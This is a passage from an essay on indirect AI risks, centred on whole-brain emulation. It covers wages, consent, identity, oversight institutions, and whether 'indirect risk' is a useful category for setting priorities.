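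| Mass unemployment | Almost entirely, in the form people now fear | Over years, as firms adopt AI | Only if the AI systems doing the work have interests | Governments can replace income quickly, but lost skills and influence return slowly |
| Concentrated political power | Partly: rulers have managed it without AI, but needed many helpers | Days for a coup, years for a gradual takeover | Not necessarily | Hard to reverse if the regime solves the problem of succession |

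Emulation differs from most of these effects because it would probably add people whose interests count. A government can destroy a stock of pathogens without wronging anyone, but a million emulated people might object to being deleted, hire lawyers or resist, and they might be right to. If the government let them keep running, it would still have to decide what they were entitled to. These decisions would be much easier to make before anyone made the first copy.

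In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scores catastrophes that could happen even if AI systems never worked against their operators. He rates war as highly severe and moderately plausible, and lasting totalitarianism as less plausible and slightly less severe. He rates gradual decay, which includes unrest over lost jobs, as the most plausible and the least severe. He describes the scores as initial intuition.

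Martin analyses eight weapons technologies, including nanoweapons as a long-term risk, but not emulation. He puts suffering among conscious AI systems in a fourth group, for futures that are much worse than they might have been but not obviously dystopian. He gives this group question marks instead of scores and leaves it outside the scope of his report. An emulated workforce that suffered while the economy boomed would probably belong in this group.

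The effects in the table would also interact. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) suggests that several harms from AI could together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Emulation could add to several of these harms at once. An engineer who lost her salary would also lose some of her influence over politicians, perhaps just as her government was learning to manage without human officials. Bales assumes that change stays slow enough for people to respond, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. His model could therefore cover a gradual spread of emulated workers, but not an economy that doubled every month.

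### What the class implies for action

An AI system could obey its operators perfectly and still contribute to every effect in the table. If a company asked it for a faster way to trace neurons, it would provide one. An AI that also cared about consequences might warn the company or refuse, but the company could then ask a competitor's system. *What we're missing* expects advanced AI to bring structural risks even if people design it safely and use it responsibly. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise conclude that preparing for AGI involves more than aligning AI systems.

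MacAskill and Moorhouse think people cannot always leave grand challenges to more capable AI, according to Forethought's *Our research*. Emulation looks easier to postpone than most, because it would probably arrive at least a year after AGI, when AI systems could help governments draft the rules. But governments have to settle a few matters before the first scan, including what the volunteer consents to, who owns the file and how many copies its owner may run, because a legislature that waited longer would have to negotiate with people who already owned copies.

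Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend collective norms and institutions to address structural risks, because changing the behaviour of one company or country often achieves little. Such arrangements need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on what to forbid, a way to detect violations and the political means to punish them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that states can sometimes manage this. Violations would become harder to detect as emulations needed fewer chips.

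The same change in hardware would affect which kind of oversight worked best. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks she prefers a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. An international inspectorate could probably keep track of a few large sites running full emulations. If cheap imitations spread through ordinary offices, labour ministries, electoral commissions and financial regulators would each notice a different part of the problem.

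Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions well enough to predict a collapse. She replies that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would hide it, so researchers should develop ways to measure how harms compound and to spot warning signs. That is a good reason to collect the data, but she does not say where the dangerous thresholds lie. Until someone finds them, monitoring could show that engineers' pay was falling but not how close society was to breaking down.

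Some indirect risks also become less important if AI produces the same effect first. Let e be the chance that emulation arrives, h the chance that it would then cause serious harm by a particular route, and s the chance that AI has already caused the same harm. The risk that emulation adds is roughly

e × h × (1 − s)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that e is 60% and h is 5%. Emulation then adds a risk of 0.3% if s is 90%, or 2.7% if s is 10%. The effect on wages probably resembles the first case, since AI is already much cheaper than an emulation would be. A dispute over whether a woman's copy is the same person, and so owns her house, resembles the second, because an AI that wasn't copied from a person would have no such claim. People who want to prepare for emulation in particular could therefore do more good by working on consent, identity and inheritance than on wages. Rules on copying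 and voting that governments wrote for AI systems might also cover much of what emulated people would need.

If emulation has a 60% chance of arriving with advanced AI and would have had a 50% chance without it, AI is responsible for only ten percentage points of that chance, and AI companies can fairly say that most of the danger would have existed anyway. A legislature deciding whether to prepare would still need to plan for the full 60%, and would have less time if AI had brought the date forward.

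### Whether "indirect" is too broad a class

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* raises a serious objection to using such classes to set priorities. People can look at any risk structurally, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural or how much effort structural risk deserves. In a later comment, the post's author went further and called the idea a mostly unnecessary and confusing abstraction. The author wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

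The term "indirect" is at least as broad. It covers an engineered virus, a system for tracking submarines and a thousand copies of an engineer, which have little in common. A foundation that reserved a tenth of its budget for indirect risks would still have to make almost every important decision about how to spend it.

The post suggests asking narrower questions, such as how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would. For emulation, the answers differ between risks. Changing incentives is nearly the only way to prevent a collapse in wages that results from voluntary contracts, but better locks and divided encryption keys might do more than changing incentives to prevent the theft of stored minds.

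A broad class can still help people notice what they have left out. Martin describes a 2019 survey that asked researchers to divide their probabilities among five AI risk scenarios and an "Other" option. The median respondent gave "Other" 20%, and the median confidence in these estimates was 2 out of 7. If a fifth of the danger lies outside the five named scenarios, it is worth assigning someone to investigate it.

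That is a reason to study emulation, but a funder deciding how much to spend on it would still have to compare it with more immediate dangers. Bales notes that by early 2025 language models already matched experts on some measures of biological knowledge, although they probably did not yet add much to the risk of biological weapons. Emulation is further off, so most of the money should go to preventing biological weapons, but a few lawyers and economists could do useful work on emulation for very little money.
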